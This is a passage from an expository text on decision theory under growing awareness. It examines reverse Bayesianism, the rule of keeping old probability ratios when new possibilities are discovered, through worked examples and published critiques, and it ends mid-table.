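The theorems did not determine the mechanic's probability of 1/4 for the immobilizer. She could have chosen 1/100 or 9/10 and still satisfied every axiom, as long as the probabilities of the other three causes stayed in the ratio 3 : 2 : 7.

The probability given to a new possibility can matter more than the ratios between the old ones. Before the tenant thought of a sale, renting was worth 66 to her and buying 60. If she gives a sale probability *q* and keeps the old ratio, renting is worth 66 × (1 − *q*), since a sale would leave her with 0. Buying is still worth 60. She should buy if *q* is above 1/11 and rent if it is below. Her decision therefore depends on *q*, which the rule for keeping the old ratio does not determine.

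Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap. It specifies how to get from old probabilities to new ones, but not where the first ones come from. Savage inferred them from the agent's preferences, and one can infer the probability of a new possibility in the same way, from the agent's preferences after the discovery. The comparison is fair, but the gap is wider for an agent that keeps making discoveries. A Bayesian with a fixed list chooses its starting probabilities once. An agent with a growing list has to choose another one each time, with no help from the theory. (An agent that suspects it has missed something could set some probability aside in advance, as in the model of Karni and Vierø (2016), which belongs with choosing under suspected unknowns.)

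The gap also makes the theory hard to test on real choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, showed that when an agent becomes aware of new outcomes, Karni and Vierø's model allows its preferences among the actions actually available to reverse arbitrarily. This holds even if an observer knows exactly how the agent ranks the outcomes. The observer would have to offer the agent bets on the states to detect a violation of the ratio rule. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, argues that this criticism applies to how Karni and Vierø construct states, not to the ratio rule itself.

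Some applications add a small requirement. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models someone who offers another party a menu of contracts and may be unaware of some of the types that party could be. A condition called wariness requires her to give positive probability to at least some of the new types she becomes aware of. The model also preserves probability ratios only among the types she can't rule out, because the other party may have had a motive for making her aware of the new ones.

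### What independence adds

A new outcome creates several new states at once, and the ratio rule does not specify how to divide probability among them. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) determines the division by also assuming act independence, which means that how one action would turn out is statistically independent of how any other would turn out, as with separate slot machines.

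Return to the nine-cell grid, and suppose that the tenant at first gave each of the four old states a probability of 1/4. She then learns that renting would leave her homeless with probability 0.2, and buying with probability 0.1. By independence, the chance that neither would is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The four old states share this equally, at 0.18 each. The rest follows in the same way:

| | Buying: comfortable | Buying: short of money | Buying: homeless |
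|---|---|---|---|
| Renting: comfortable | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Renting: short of money | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Renting: homeless | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Two numbers determine all nine. The calculation is even simpler for a new action. If moving in with her brother would leave her comfortable with probability 0.7, then 0.7 of each old state's probability goes to the version of that state where she is comfortable there, and 0.3 to the version where she is not.

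Independence is a strong assumption, and whether it holds depends on the actions. Chakravarty and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of contaminating groundwater by fracking is independent of the risk of a fire when importing liquefied gas. But the risk of getting HIV from a shared needle is not independent of the risk of getting it from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is. Independence is also doubtful in the tenant's case, because losing her job would make both renting and buying go badly. The assumption also applies to her old actions, so it fits only an agent that already treated those as independent.

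Without independence, the agent needs to know a correlation too. Suppose an agent gives an old state *s* the probability *p*, and a newly discovered action has some outcome with probability *d*. The probability that both hold is

*d* × *p* + *r* × √( *d*(1 − *d*) × *p*(1 − *p*) )

where *r* is the correlation between them. If *d* and *p* are both 0.5, this comes to 0.25 when they are independent, and to 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 when the correlation is 0.6. For a new link the correlation enters through a quadratic equation. For a new outcome that could follow several actions, the agent must also know how likely those actions are to have it together.

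In every case, Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns the basic probabilities, such as the 0.2 and 0.1 above, as part of the discovery. This is sometimes realistic. In related work on accident law, they argue that when a court announces a new standard of care after an unforeseen kind of harm, other people who might cause that harm can work out how likely it is. But a discovery does not always come with such information, and act independence does not supply it.

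### Discoveries that rule out old states

Karni and Vierø's original theorems assume that every state the agent thought possible remains possible after it discovers a new outcome. Scientific discoveries often violate this assumption. In the Michelson–Morley experiment, physicists compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions. They expected a difference if the earth moves through an aether, the substance thought to fill space, but did not find it. The result helped lead to new theories and counted strongly against possibilities physicists had taken for granted.

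Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø extend the model to such cases and illustrate it with an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure to miss next month's competition but compete again next year. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of competing next month, and otherwise he will compete next year. He then discovers that the drug is addictive and that he will need rehabilitation if he takes it. This discovery removes the state in which the drug lets him compete next month and adds a possible state in which he takes it and never competes again.

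The revised theorem requires the agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of only those states he considers possible both before and after the discovery. The athlete has only one such state, in which he competes next year whatever he does. With no ratio to preserve, the theorem does not restrict his new probabilities.

He could also reach the same final beliefs in two steps, by first adding the new state and later ruling out the old one. The difference matters if he has to decide in between. Suppose that competing next month is worth 100 to him, next year 60, and never 0. (The numbers are invented.)

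| Stage | Next month, with drug | Next year, with drug | Never, with drug | Value of drug | Value of no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 80 | 60 |
| New state added | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 64 | 60 |
| Old state ruled out | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 40 | 60 |

At the second stage, he would still take the drug. At the third, taking it is a dominated strategy, because he is certain to compete next year without it, and taking it cannot improve his outcome but may worsen it.

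The theory does not determine which old states a discovery rules out. Karni and colleagues accept this and note that people disagree about such things. Many took modern genetics to refute the idea that organisms can inherit acquired characteristics, but Lysenko revived the idea in the Soviet Union long afterwards, in the 1930s. They justify keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving states by arguing that evidence can falsify a claim but can only support a true one. That is not a very good reason, because evidence often makes one surviving possibility more likely than another without falsifying either, and an agent may well receive such evidence along with a discovery.

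### Discovery mixed with ordinary evidence

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers a rule for agents that learn of new possibilities and receive evidence at the same time. In his main example, a patient has one of three diseases and gives A probability 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. The patient can't conditionalize on this because he had never heard of C2 and had no probability for it.

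Piermont's rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, requires the patient to revise as if he had first divided C's probability between the variants and then conditionalized.

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for C as a whole | |
| After dividing C equally | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

He could also have divided C unequally. If he had given all of C's probability to C1, A would have stayed at 1/2, and if he had given it all to C2, A would have risen to 2/3. However he divides C, A must remain twice as likely as B, because the evidence rules out no part of either. Neither A nor B can become less likely. When the discovery brings no evidence, the second step changes nothing and the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

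Piermont shows that the rule is equivalent to a condition on bets. An agent's preference between two bets may reverse only if the evidence ruled out part of the event on which the bet that lost favor pays. The patient may lose interest in insurance against C, but he can't start to prefer insurance against A to insurance against B if he was indifferent before.

In some cases the rule allows almost anything. Recall the tenant who gave a rent rise probability 0.4, and suppose she has never thought about renovation. She hears of the possibility and learns at once that the landlord will renovate. Neither of her old states settled whether he would, so she has to divide both. The table shows two ways to do it:

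| | Rise, renovation | Rise, no renovation | No rise, renovation | No rise, no renovation | Probability of a rise once she learns of the renovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second division | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.17 |

Both divisions satisfy reverse Bayesianism because they preserve the old probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but after the evidence a rise is much more likely under one and much less likely under the other. The only firm restriction is that what she thought impossible stays impossible. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift, because it changes how the agent sees every possibility it had considered. He thinks this freedom is appropriate, since nothing in the agent's earlier beliefs bears on how to interpret the news. That seems right, but it means reverse Bayesianism constrains the agent least when a discovery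 affects every possibility it had considered.

He also considers agents that make a series of such discoveries. If each revision follows the rule, and the agent never learns something it had thought impossible, then its beliefs at any two stages also fit the rule. One can also recover its beliefs at every earlier stage from a single set of probabilities over the final, most detailed list, by ignoring distinctions the agent had not yet drawn and conditionalizing on what it knew at that stage. An observer with the final list could therefore describe the agent's whole history as that of one ordinary Bayesian. The agent could not have used those probabilities at the start, because it had not thought of most of the things they are about.

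### An agent unsure of its own probabilities

Schipper's 2025 note shows that an agent can apply reverse Bayesianism at every step and still seem to break it. Suppose an agent is choosing between two probability distributions, one that gives a claim probability 1/2 and one that gives it 2/3. The agent is 90% confident in the first and 10% in the second, and acts on whichever it thinks is more likely to be right, so it gives the claim probability 1/2.

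Then the agent becomes aware of a second claim and has to extend both sets to cover it. The ratio rule permits many extensions. Suppose the agent considers ten extensions of the first set and spreads its 90% confidence evenly over them, at 9% each, but considers only one extension of the second set, which keeps the full 10%. That extension is now the most likely candidate, so the agent switches to it and gives the original claim a probability of 2/3. The same thing can happen however confident the agent was at first, as long as it considers enough extensions of the first set; at 99% confidence, a hundred are enough.

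The example depends on the agent using only one candidate. If it averaged the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each, it would give the claim a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after the discovery. Schipper presents the procedure as both a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and a generalization of it, suited to discoveries that make the agent less confident in its earlier assumptions. There is a separate dispute about whether agents should keep their old ratios in such cases.

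### Expected utility before and after

Karni and Vierø's theorems do not independently support the coherence argument, because they assume axioms that already imply expected utility maximization. At every level of awareness, they impose Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and a version of Continuity, among other axioms. The statistician Francis Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann had already proved that an agent satisfying such axioms maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. Karni and Vierø apply this result separately to the agent's preferences before and after the discovery. Their axioms linking the two sets of preferences add only that utilities for old outcomes and ratios between old probabilities stay the same.

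The theorems therefore can't show that an agent with growing awareness must maximize expected utility. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they don't cover what an agent would lose by violating the axioms. If an agent's preferences were incomplete before a discovery, or became incomplete because of it, the theorems would not apply.

The ratio rule does not depend on expected utility either. In their later paper, Karni and Vierø replace expected utility with a weaker assumption, probabilistic sophistication. A probabilistically sophisticated agent uses one set of probabilities to turn each action into a lottery over outcomes, and prefers better chances to worse ones. But it need not rank lotteries by their expected utility, so it can have the preferences in the Allais paradox. They also weaken awareness consistency so that it covers only comparisons between a bet on a single old state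 and a lottery with known odds. They still get the same ratio formula, and conclude that "reverse Bayesianism is independent of the expected utility hypothesis."

The weaker theory permits some behavior that the original ruled out. Suppose an agent prefers a bond that is certain to pay 50 to a share that will pay either 120 or nothing. It then discovers a further possible state in which both pay nothing. The original axioms require it to keep preferring the bond, because the two pay the same in the new state, but the weaker axioms allow it to switch to the share. It might switch because it had preferred the bond for its certain payment, which is no longer certain.

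A discovery can lead an agent to stop maximizing expected utility. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, start with an agent that maximizes expected utility and allow it to become unsure of the probabilities once its list of possibilities has grown. It then uses a range of probabilities and judges each action by the lowest expected utility in that range. If the tenant could only place the probability of a sale between 0.05 and 0.2, she would value renting at 52.8, its expected utility at a probability of 0.2, and would buy.

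All of these models keep Completeness. An agent that judges actions by their worst case can still compare any two actions, and so can a probabilistically sophisticated agent. So none of them covers an agent that discovers a new outcome and has a preferential gap between it and some of the old ones.

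## Deciding whether old probability ratios should be kept

Karni and Vierø's theorems show which axioms lead to reverse Bayesianism, but not whether an agent should accept those axioms. Philosophers have tested the rule more directly by describing a discovery, asking what a sensible person would believe after making it, and checking whether the old probabilities keep their ratios. The ratios sometimes stay the same, but in some simple cases they clearly should not.

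### Changing only what the discovery affects

The main argument for keeping the ratios is that a discovery should change only the beliefs it gives the agent a reason to change. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, illustrates this with a horse race. You have studied two horses, Speedy and Steady, and worked out how likely each is to win. At the last minute you hear that a third horse is running, about which you know nothing. Bradley applies three principles:

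- Your new list should include the possibility that the third horse wins.
- Your new probabilities should be consistent.
- If what you learned gives you no reason to revise some part of your beliefs, you should leave that part alone.

Suppose you had given Speedy 0.6 and Steady 0.4, and you now give the newcomer 0.25. Hearing about a third horse doesn't tell you which of the other two is faster, so they should stay in the ratio three to two, at 0.45 and 0.30. (If Speedy runs badly in a larger field, you have received relevant information along with the discovery, and Bradley would include that in the model too.)

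His 2017 book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, makes the same argument about refinement. Suppose you think tomorrow will be cold and cloudy with probability 0.2, and then you realize that the day could be humid or dry. Finding that your categories were too coarse gives you no reason to change the 0.2.

Conditionalization follows a similar principle. When you learn that B is true, the probability of B changes, but the probability of everything else given B stays the same. Wenmackers and Romeijn, whom Steele and Stefánsson quote, use this analogy to argue that a new scientific theory should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones.

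### The singer in the shower

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) describes a case where the rule fails badly. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's apartment. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give probability 0.5 to the claim that a tenant is singing. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

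You gave "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" the same probability, so the rule requires them to stay equal. But if the singer might be another tenant, "a tenant is singing" must be more likely than "Bob is singing". The two can stay equal only if you give zero probability to the other tenant being the singer.

Applying the rule only to claims that can't both be true doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" were equally likely and cover every possibility, so each must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob were also equally likely, so Bob must stay at 0.5 too, which again leaves zero probability for the other tenant. Conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero, so if the singer then shouted that he and Bob were both tenants, you would have no way to update on what you had heard.

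A natural repair is to preserve only the ratio between the most specific possibilities, here Bob and the landlord. If you give the other tenant 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each, and the probability of "a tenant" rises to 0.6. That seems right, since you have just thought of another tenant who could be singing.

Mahtani's next example shows that this repair does not always work. You know that a ten pence coin is fair, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. So you give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The table gives Stonehenge a probability of 0.2 and compares two ways of adjusting the other probabilities.

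| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge | Tails in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not on your list | 0.5 |
| Keeping the ratio of heads to lion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keeping the ratio of heads to tails | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The repair that worked in the shower example raises the probability of tails to 0.6 here, although you still know that the coin is fair. Stonehenge's 0.2 should come entirely from the lion's probability, which keeps tails at 0.5.

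The two examples have the same formal structure and the same initial probabilities. Heads corresponds to the landlord, tails to "a tenant", the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both examples, and she is right if the restriction can refer only to the initial probabilities and the logical relations between the claims. The right answers must differ because of something else about the agent.

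Mahtani suggests that the agent's unconscious attitudes determine whether the old ratios should be kept. Suppose you discover that another tenant is singing. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared housing, but astonished if you have often stayed there and know both men well. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so Mahtani argues that you must already have had some attitude toward the possibility. If that attitude was a probability, ordinary conditionalization may explain how your beliefs change.

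Bradley doubts that such dispositions can justify a belief. Someone who has never heard of quetzals might accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". She would then bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but that is no reason for her to give this claim a probability of 0.5 once she learns what quetzals are. Mahtani does not extend her account to radically new concepts. Her account is most plausible for things that have slipped the agent's mind, such as other tenants, where the agent has relevant knowledge to draw on.

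### Matching old claims with new ones

Bradley calls Mahtani's objection "completely sound", but thinks a reformulated rule can avoid it. He adopts a proposal from Joe Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), which divides awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its list of possibilities and decides which claim on the new list corresponds to each claim on the old one. It then extends its probabilities to the new list.

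In the shower example, you used to treat "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as the same possibility. On the new list, it could match either the possibility for Bob alone or the possibilities for Bob and the other tenant combined. Either choice gives consistent results, and you get the zero only if you make both at once. Bradley thinks it is natural to match the old possibility with Bob alone in the shower example, but to match the old "tails" with the lion and Stonehenge combined in the coin example. The ratio rule then gives the sensible answer in both.

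The drawback is that the rule now requires a way of matching claims but does not provide one. Bradley admits that it still lacks a substantial account of why an agent should match them in one way rather than another. Roussos recommends that agents keep their earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities wherever the discovery leaves it unaffected. This fits the coin example, since Stonehenge gives you no reason to doubt that heads and tails are equally likely. But Roussos develops the proposal only for a special case and calls it partial.

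### Treating every discovery as a refinement

The matching problem would not arise if old claims never changed their place on the list. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement, including what looks like expansion. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, never having heard of short stories. According to de Canson, this person's list already has a third entry, "something else". When they learn about short stories, that entry splits into "short stories" and "something else still". With invented numbers:

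| | Novel | Poems | Short stories | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | not on the list | 0.2 |
| After | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

"Something else" is a catch-all, and many philosophers have objected that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to possibilities they can't describe. De Canson answers that people often know something relevant about a catch-all. If the friend who bought the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that the current ones will fail too. Ordinary claims can be just as hard to assess as catch-alls. If a physicist tells a layperson that the two leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands these no better than "some other theory".

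On this view, Mahtani's examples could differ in where you set aside probability for the unexpected. In the shower example, you might have started with 0.45 for Bob, 0.45 for the landlord and 0.1 for someone else. In the coin example, you might have started with 0.5 for heads, 0.48 for the lion and 0.02 for some other design on the tails side. The new possibility's probability would then come from the amount you had set aside, and the other probabilities would stay the same.

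This works only if you left some probability for other possibilities. Someone who was certain that every tails side shows a lion gave the alternative probability zero, and de Canson's orthodox Bayesian cannot raise it. De Canson holds that anyone who considers novels and poems must also consider "neither", because a consistent set of claims includes the negation of each one. Steele and Stefánsson reply that an agent can include a catch-all, but that rationality does not obviously require one. The proposal also cannot defend the ratio rule against counterexamples that are already refinements, as two of those below are.

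### Discoveries that favor one old possibility

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can work like evidence. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, but you then see her going into your best friend's house and become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The suggestion should lower your probability that they are having an affair relative to your probability that they are simply warm friends.

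Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose you now think a party is as likely as not.

| | Affair | Warm friends | Acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After, if there is no party | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After, if there is a party | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| After, overall | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

At first you considered an affair eight times as likely as a warm friendship. Now you consider it only slightly more likely, and this seems entirely reasonable. Similarly, when physicists learned about special relativity and came to accept it, they changed their view of how likely it was that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

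The table also suggests a weaker rule. Your overall probabilities have changed, but your probabilities on the assumption that there is no party are the same as before. Steele and Stefánsson call this condition Awareness Rigidity:

P_new(A | T) = P(A)

Here T is roughly the claim that the truth lies among the old possibilities. They think defenders of reverse Bayesianism really mean this, but they reject it as a general rule because of a third example.

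You are deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows only foreign films. You know that tonight's film is in French or German and that it is a thriller or a comedy, and you think the two genres equally likely. Then you realize that the difficulty of the language also matters, because your French and German are poor. You expect easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The language must be either easy or hard, so the discovery has only subdivided the old possibilities, and T covers all of them. Awareness Rigidity would therefore keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5.

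Defenders of the ratio rule have three ways to resist these examples.

Defenders of the rule can say that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party. There is then no old ratio to preserve, so the example does not violate the rule. But if any discovery can change the meaning of the old claims, the rule no longer constrains anything.

They can also say that your earlier reasoning was careless, because you already knew what the cinema owner was like and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson accept that you had most of what you needed to infer this, but point out that the inference also depended on the difficulty of the language, which you had not considered. It is also hard to see why you should keep your old ratios after finding that they rested on a mistake.

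The most promising reply divides each example into a discovery and a later change of mind. In the surprise party example, you would first add a party to the possibilities you consider, while still treating an affair as eight times as likely as a warm friendship. You would then think about what a party implies and revise the ratio. Bradley takes this view and says we should model the revision separately, "downstream" from the discovery.

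Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. You received no new evidence, so you would have to learn something spontaneously. Bradley can answer that real people do change their minds by drawing inferences, which his theory allows. But between the two steps, you would have to believe that people planning a surprise party are eight times as likely to be having an affair as to be warm friends, which you never believed. And if the ratio rule applies only to this intermediate stage, it does not restrict the probabilities you end up with and act on. Splitting the change into two steps makes more sense when something identifiable happens at the second step, as with Piermont's patient, whose doctor mentions a variant of a disease and also reports that the tests have ruled it out.

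### Equal thirds and equal quarters

*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example in which the discovery contains no hint about the old possibilities. You wonder about your friend Jan's politics. You know of three positions (liberal, centrist and conservative) and have no information about how common they are, so you give each a probability of 1/3. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals.

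| | Ordoliberal | Classical liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old ratios, with an even split | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Starting again with four positions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Pettigrew thinks you might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of one quarter. You divided your probability equally before because you had no information. You still have none, and you would have chosen equal quarters if you had known about all four positions from the start. But this makes a liberal twice as likely as a conservative, when you used to consider them equally likely.

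One could object that "ordoliberal" is a subcategory and does not belong on the same level as "conservative". Pettigrew replies that political movements compete to have their position recognized as a main category, so the standard levels are weak evidence of how many people belong to each category.

That is a fair answer, but his method lets anyone change your probabilities just by inventing more labels. Suppose someone now lists five kinds of conservative, making eight positions in all. If you start again with equal shares, the probability that Jan is a conservative rises to 5/8, even though you have learned nothing about Jan or about how many conservatives there are.

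Pettigrew's example is therefore persuasive only if the original probabilities of one third came from counting labels. If they came from a survey of people like Jan, the new distinction would give you no reason to discard the survey.

Under Roussos's method, probabilities of a quarter each could satisfy the ratio rule if you matched the old "liberal" with "ordoliberal" and treated classical liberals as an addition. This would be strange, because you never used "liberal" to mean only ordoliberals. But if an agent is free to match claims however it likes, the rule excludes little.

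### When a discovery is irrelevant to a pair

In their book, Steele and Stefánsson replace the general rule with a restricted one. The ratio between two old claims A and B stays the same if two conditions hold:

- Awareness Rigidity holds for both A and B.
- The discovery is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. This means either that both are impossible given the new possibilities, or that their ratio given the new possibilities is the same as their old ratio.

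The proof is short. The new probability of A has two parts:

P_new(A) = P_new(A | old) × P_new(old) + P_new(A | new) × P_new(new)

"Old" means that one of the old possibilities is true, and "new" that one of the added ones is. The probability of B has the same two parts. By the first condition, the parts that come from the old possibilities are in the ratio P(A) to P(B). By the second, the parts that come from the new possibilities are either in the same ratio or both zero. So the totals are in that ratio too. (In a pure refinement there are no added possibilities, so only the first part remains.)

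Suppose the tenant who is thinking of buying an apartment believes that her new neighbors are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. Then she realizes that the owner could sell. A sale has no bearing on whether the neighbors are noisy, so both conditions hold and she keeps the ratio at two to one. In the surprise party example, the second condition fails because a party is evidence for warm friends over an affair.

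The coin example shows why the first condition is needed. Neither heads nor the lion can come up if Stonehenge does, so the discovery counts as irrelevant to that pair. Mahtani used the coin as a counterexample to an earlier version of the restricted rule, which lacked the first condition and so would have kept heads and the lion equally likely. If heads, the lion and Stonehenge have the sensible probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the lion given that Stonehenge doesn't come up is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. It was 0.5 before, so Awareness Rigidity fails and the restricted rule does not apply.

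Steele and Stefánsson do not consider this rule a norm of rationality. Any agent that meets both conditions will keep the ratio as a matter of arithmetic, so telling it to do so adds nothing. The rule describes when a discovery leaves the ratio unchanged, and does not require the agent to meet the conditions.

They conclude that no general rule of conservative change exists for growing awareness, because there is no clear boundary between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it doesn't. Their examples make a strong case against any rule that refers only to the old probabilities. They make a weaker case against Bradley's third principle, that one should not revise a belief without a reason, because a new possibility can itself be a reason to revise, as the surprise party is.

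### Doubts about the original probabilities

A discovery can also make an agent doubt its old probabilities as a whole. In his October 2025 note, Schipper asks why an agent should keep ratios it formed from a list it now knows is incomplete. In his example, discussed earlier, an agent trusts one set of probabilities far more than another but switches to the second after a discovery, because it has divided its confidence in the first among many extensions.

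The agent's total confidence in the extensions of each original set has not changed, so in that respect it follows the ratio rule. The agent can appear to break the rule only if it has some doubt about its original probabilities and the rule allows more than one way to extend them.

Schipper suggests that the ratio rule suits ordinary discoveries, and that his extended version may suit transformative ones, which lead people to reconsider their whole outlook. The distinction is sensible, but his example doesn't show that such a switch is justified. The first set of probabilities lost its lead only because the agent could think of more ways to extend it, and that isn't evidence against the set. In the surprise party case, you have a better reason to doubt the old ratios, because you had overlooked an innocent explanation for what you saw.

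Schipper still expects the rule to be widely useful in economics. Many results about contracts depend on the relative probabilities of different types of customer, and the rule lets economists keep those ratios when someone's awareness changes. This is a good reason to use the rule in models where discoveries don't favor one type over another.

### Telling the cases apart

The examples suggest a practical test: ask what the old ratio rested on, and whether the discovery has undermined it.

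| Pair of old claims | What the ratio rested on | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy and Steady | The records of the two horses | Yes |
| Bob and the landlord | Both live there, and nothing favors either | Yes |
| The landlord and "a tenant" | The belief that Bob is the only tenant | No |
| Heads and tails | The coin is fair | Yes |
| Heads and the lion | The belief that every tails side shows a lion | No |
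| An affair and a warm friendship | The belief that there was no innocent explanation for the visit | No |
| Liberal and conservative | A survey | Yes |
| Liberal and conservative | A count of the known positions | Not necessarily |

If it isn't clear whether to keep an old ratio, an agent can use the restricted rule as a check. It first supposes that the new possibility is false and asks whether the old ratio still seems right. It then supposes that the possibility is true and asks whether this favors one of the two claims. For a refinement like the one in the cinema example, it asks instead whether the new distinction is connected with either claim. An agent can apply this test only if it remembers the reasons for its probabilities. If it has stored only the probabilities, it can't tell the coin case from the shower case. And if a discovery is so new that the agent has no idea how it bears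 on the old claims, the test is inconclusive.

Mistakes are possible in both directions. If you keep the ratio of heads to the lion, you will pay up to $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 on tails. The bet is worth $0.50, so you will lose an average of $0.10 each time you pay $0.60. You could notice this mistake without tossing the coin, because a probability of 0.6 for tails contradicts your knowledge that the coin is fair. Giving the other tenant probability zero is worse, because no later evidence can correct it.

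The opposite mistake is to discard a ratio that you had good reason to keep. If you respond to the third horse by giving each horse a probability of 1/3, you ignore what you learned about Speedy and Steady. You will then pay up to $0.33 for a bet that returns $1 if Steady wins. If you had instead set aside 0.25 for the newcomer and kept the ratio your research supported for the other two, you would value that bet at only $0.30.

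## Valuing new outcomes and new actions

After an agent settles its new probabilities, it still needs values for the outcomes it has discovered before it can compare its actions. Under Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences, which keeps the ranking of old lotteries fixed, the new utility function gives every old outcome the same utility as before and can give a new outcome any utility.

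### Placing a new outcome on the scale

The old numbers survive because an agent's ranking of lotteries determines its utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. If the ranking of old lotteries is the same before and after, then for every old outcome *c*,

U_new(*c*) = *b* × U_old(*c*) + *a*, with *b* above zero

and we can choose the zero and unit so that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

A gamble with stated odds then fixes the value of the new outcome. The tenant from the earlier examples valued renting at 90 if the rent stayed the same and at 30 if it rose. After she thinks of a sale, we can offer her a gamble that gives her the old rent with probability *p* and leaves her homeless otherwise. We look for the *p* at which she is indifferent between this gamble and the higher rent for certain:

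30 = *p* × 90 + (1 − *p*) × U(homeless)

If she accepts the gamble at *p* = 1/3, homelessness is worth 0, as in the earlier table. If she insists on 0.9, it is worth −510. If she gives a sale a probability of 0.05, renting is worth 62.7 with the first value and 37.2 with the second, while buying is worth 60. Because we state the gamble's odds, her answer does not depend on how likely she thinks a sale is, so the method measures her values separately from her beliefs.

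The axioms allow both answers. They also leave open the probability of a new possibility, so after a discovery neither the new possibility's probability nor the new outcome's utility is fixed, and either one can determine what the agent does.

### When one outcome turns out to be two

Invariant risk preferences seems harmless when a discovery only adds an outcome. It fails when the discovery splits one. Suppose a man is planning a holiday. He values a week on the coast at 10, a week in the mountains at 8 and staying at home at 0, so he prefers the coast. Then it occurs to him that the coast might be crowded. He values a quiet week there at 12 and a crowded week at 2, and he thinks the two equally likely. The coast is now worth

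0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7

so he prefers the mountains. He maximized expected utility before and after, and nobody told him anything about the coast. His preference between two old options reversed all the same.

The axiom's defenders can reply that "a week on the coast" is no longer an outcome, so the axiom does not apply to it. That reading of the theorem is correct, but it means the theorem does not cover him. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that Karni and Vierø let the agent discover missing outcomes but keep fixed how finely it describes the outcomes it already knows.

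Defenders could also say that he meant a quiet week all along, and that a crowded week is a new outcome. That preserves his ranking of the coast and the mountains but changes his attitude to risk, which the axiom also forbids. When the coast was worth 10, he was indifferent between the mountains and an 80% chance of the coast with a 20% chance of staying at home. Now that a quiet week on the coast is worth 12, he is indifferent when the chance of the coast is only 67%.

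In Dietrich's own theory, an agent's list of outcomes can be too coarse as well as incomplete. His rule for utilities covers only the outcomes that a discovery leaves intact, and it allows their utilities to change only through a new choice of zero and unit. The mountains and home can therefore stay at 8 and 0, while the two kinds of coastal week can take any values. Dietrich also shows that an agent cannot in general keep one scale through every change of awareness. In the extreme case, a discovery splits every outcome on the list, so no old outcome remains to connect the old and new scales.

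### Telling the causes of a reversal apart

A change in the holidaymaker's beliefs or basic values could also have reversed his preference. The table shows how each change could lower the coast's value from 10 to 7.

| Cause | Value of the coast before | Value of the coast after |
|---|---|---|
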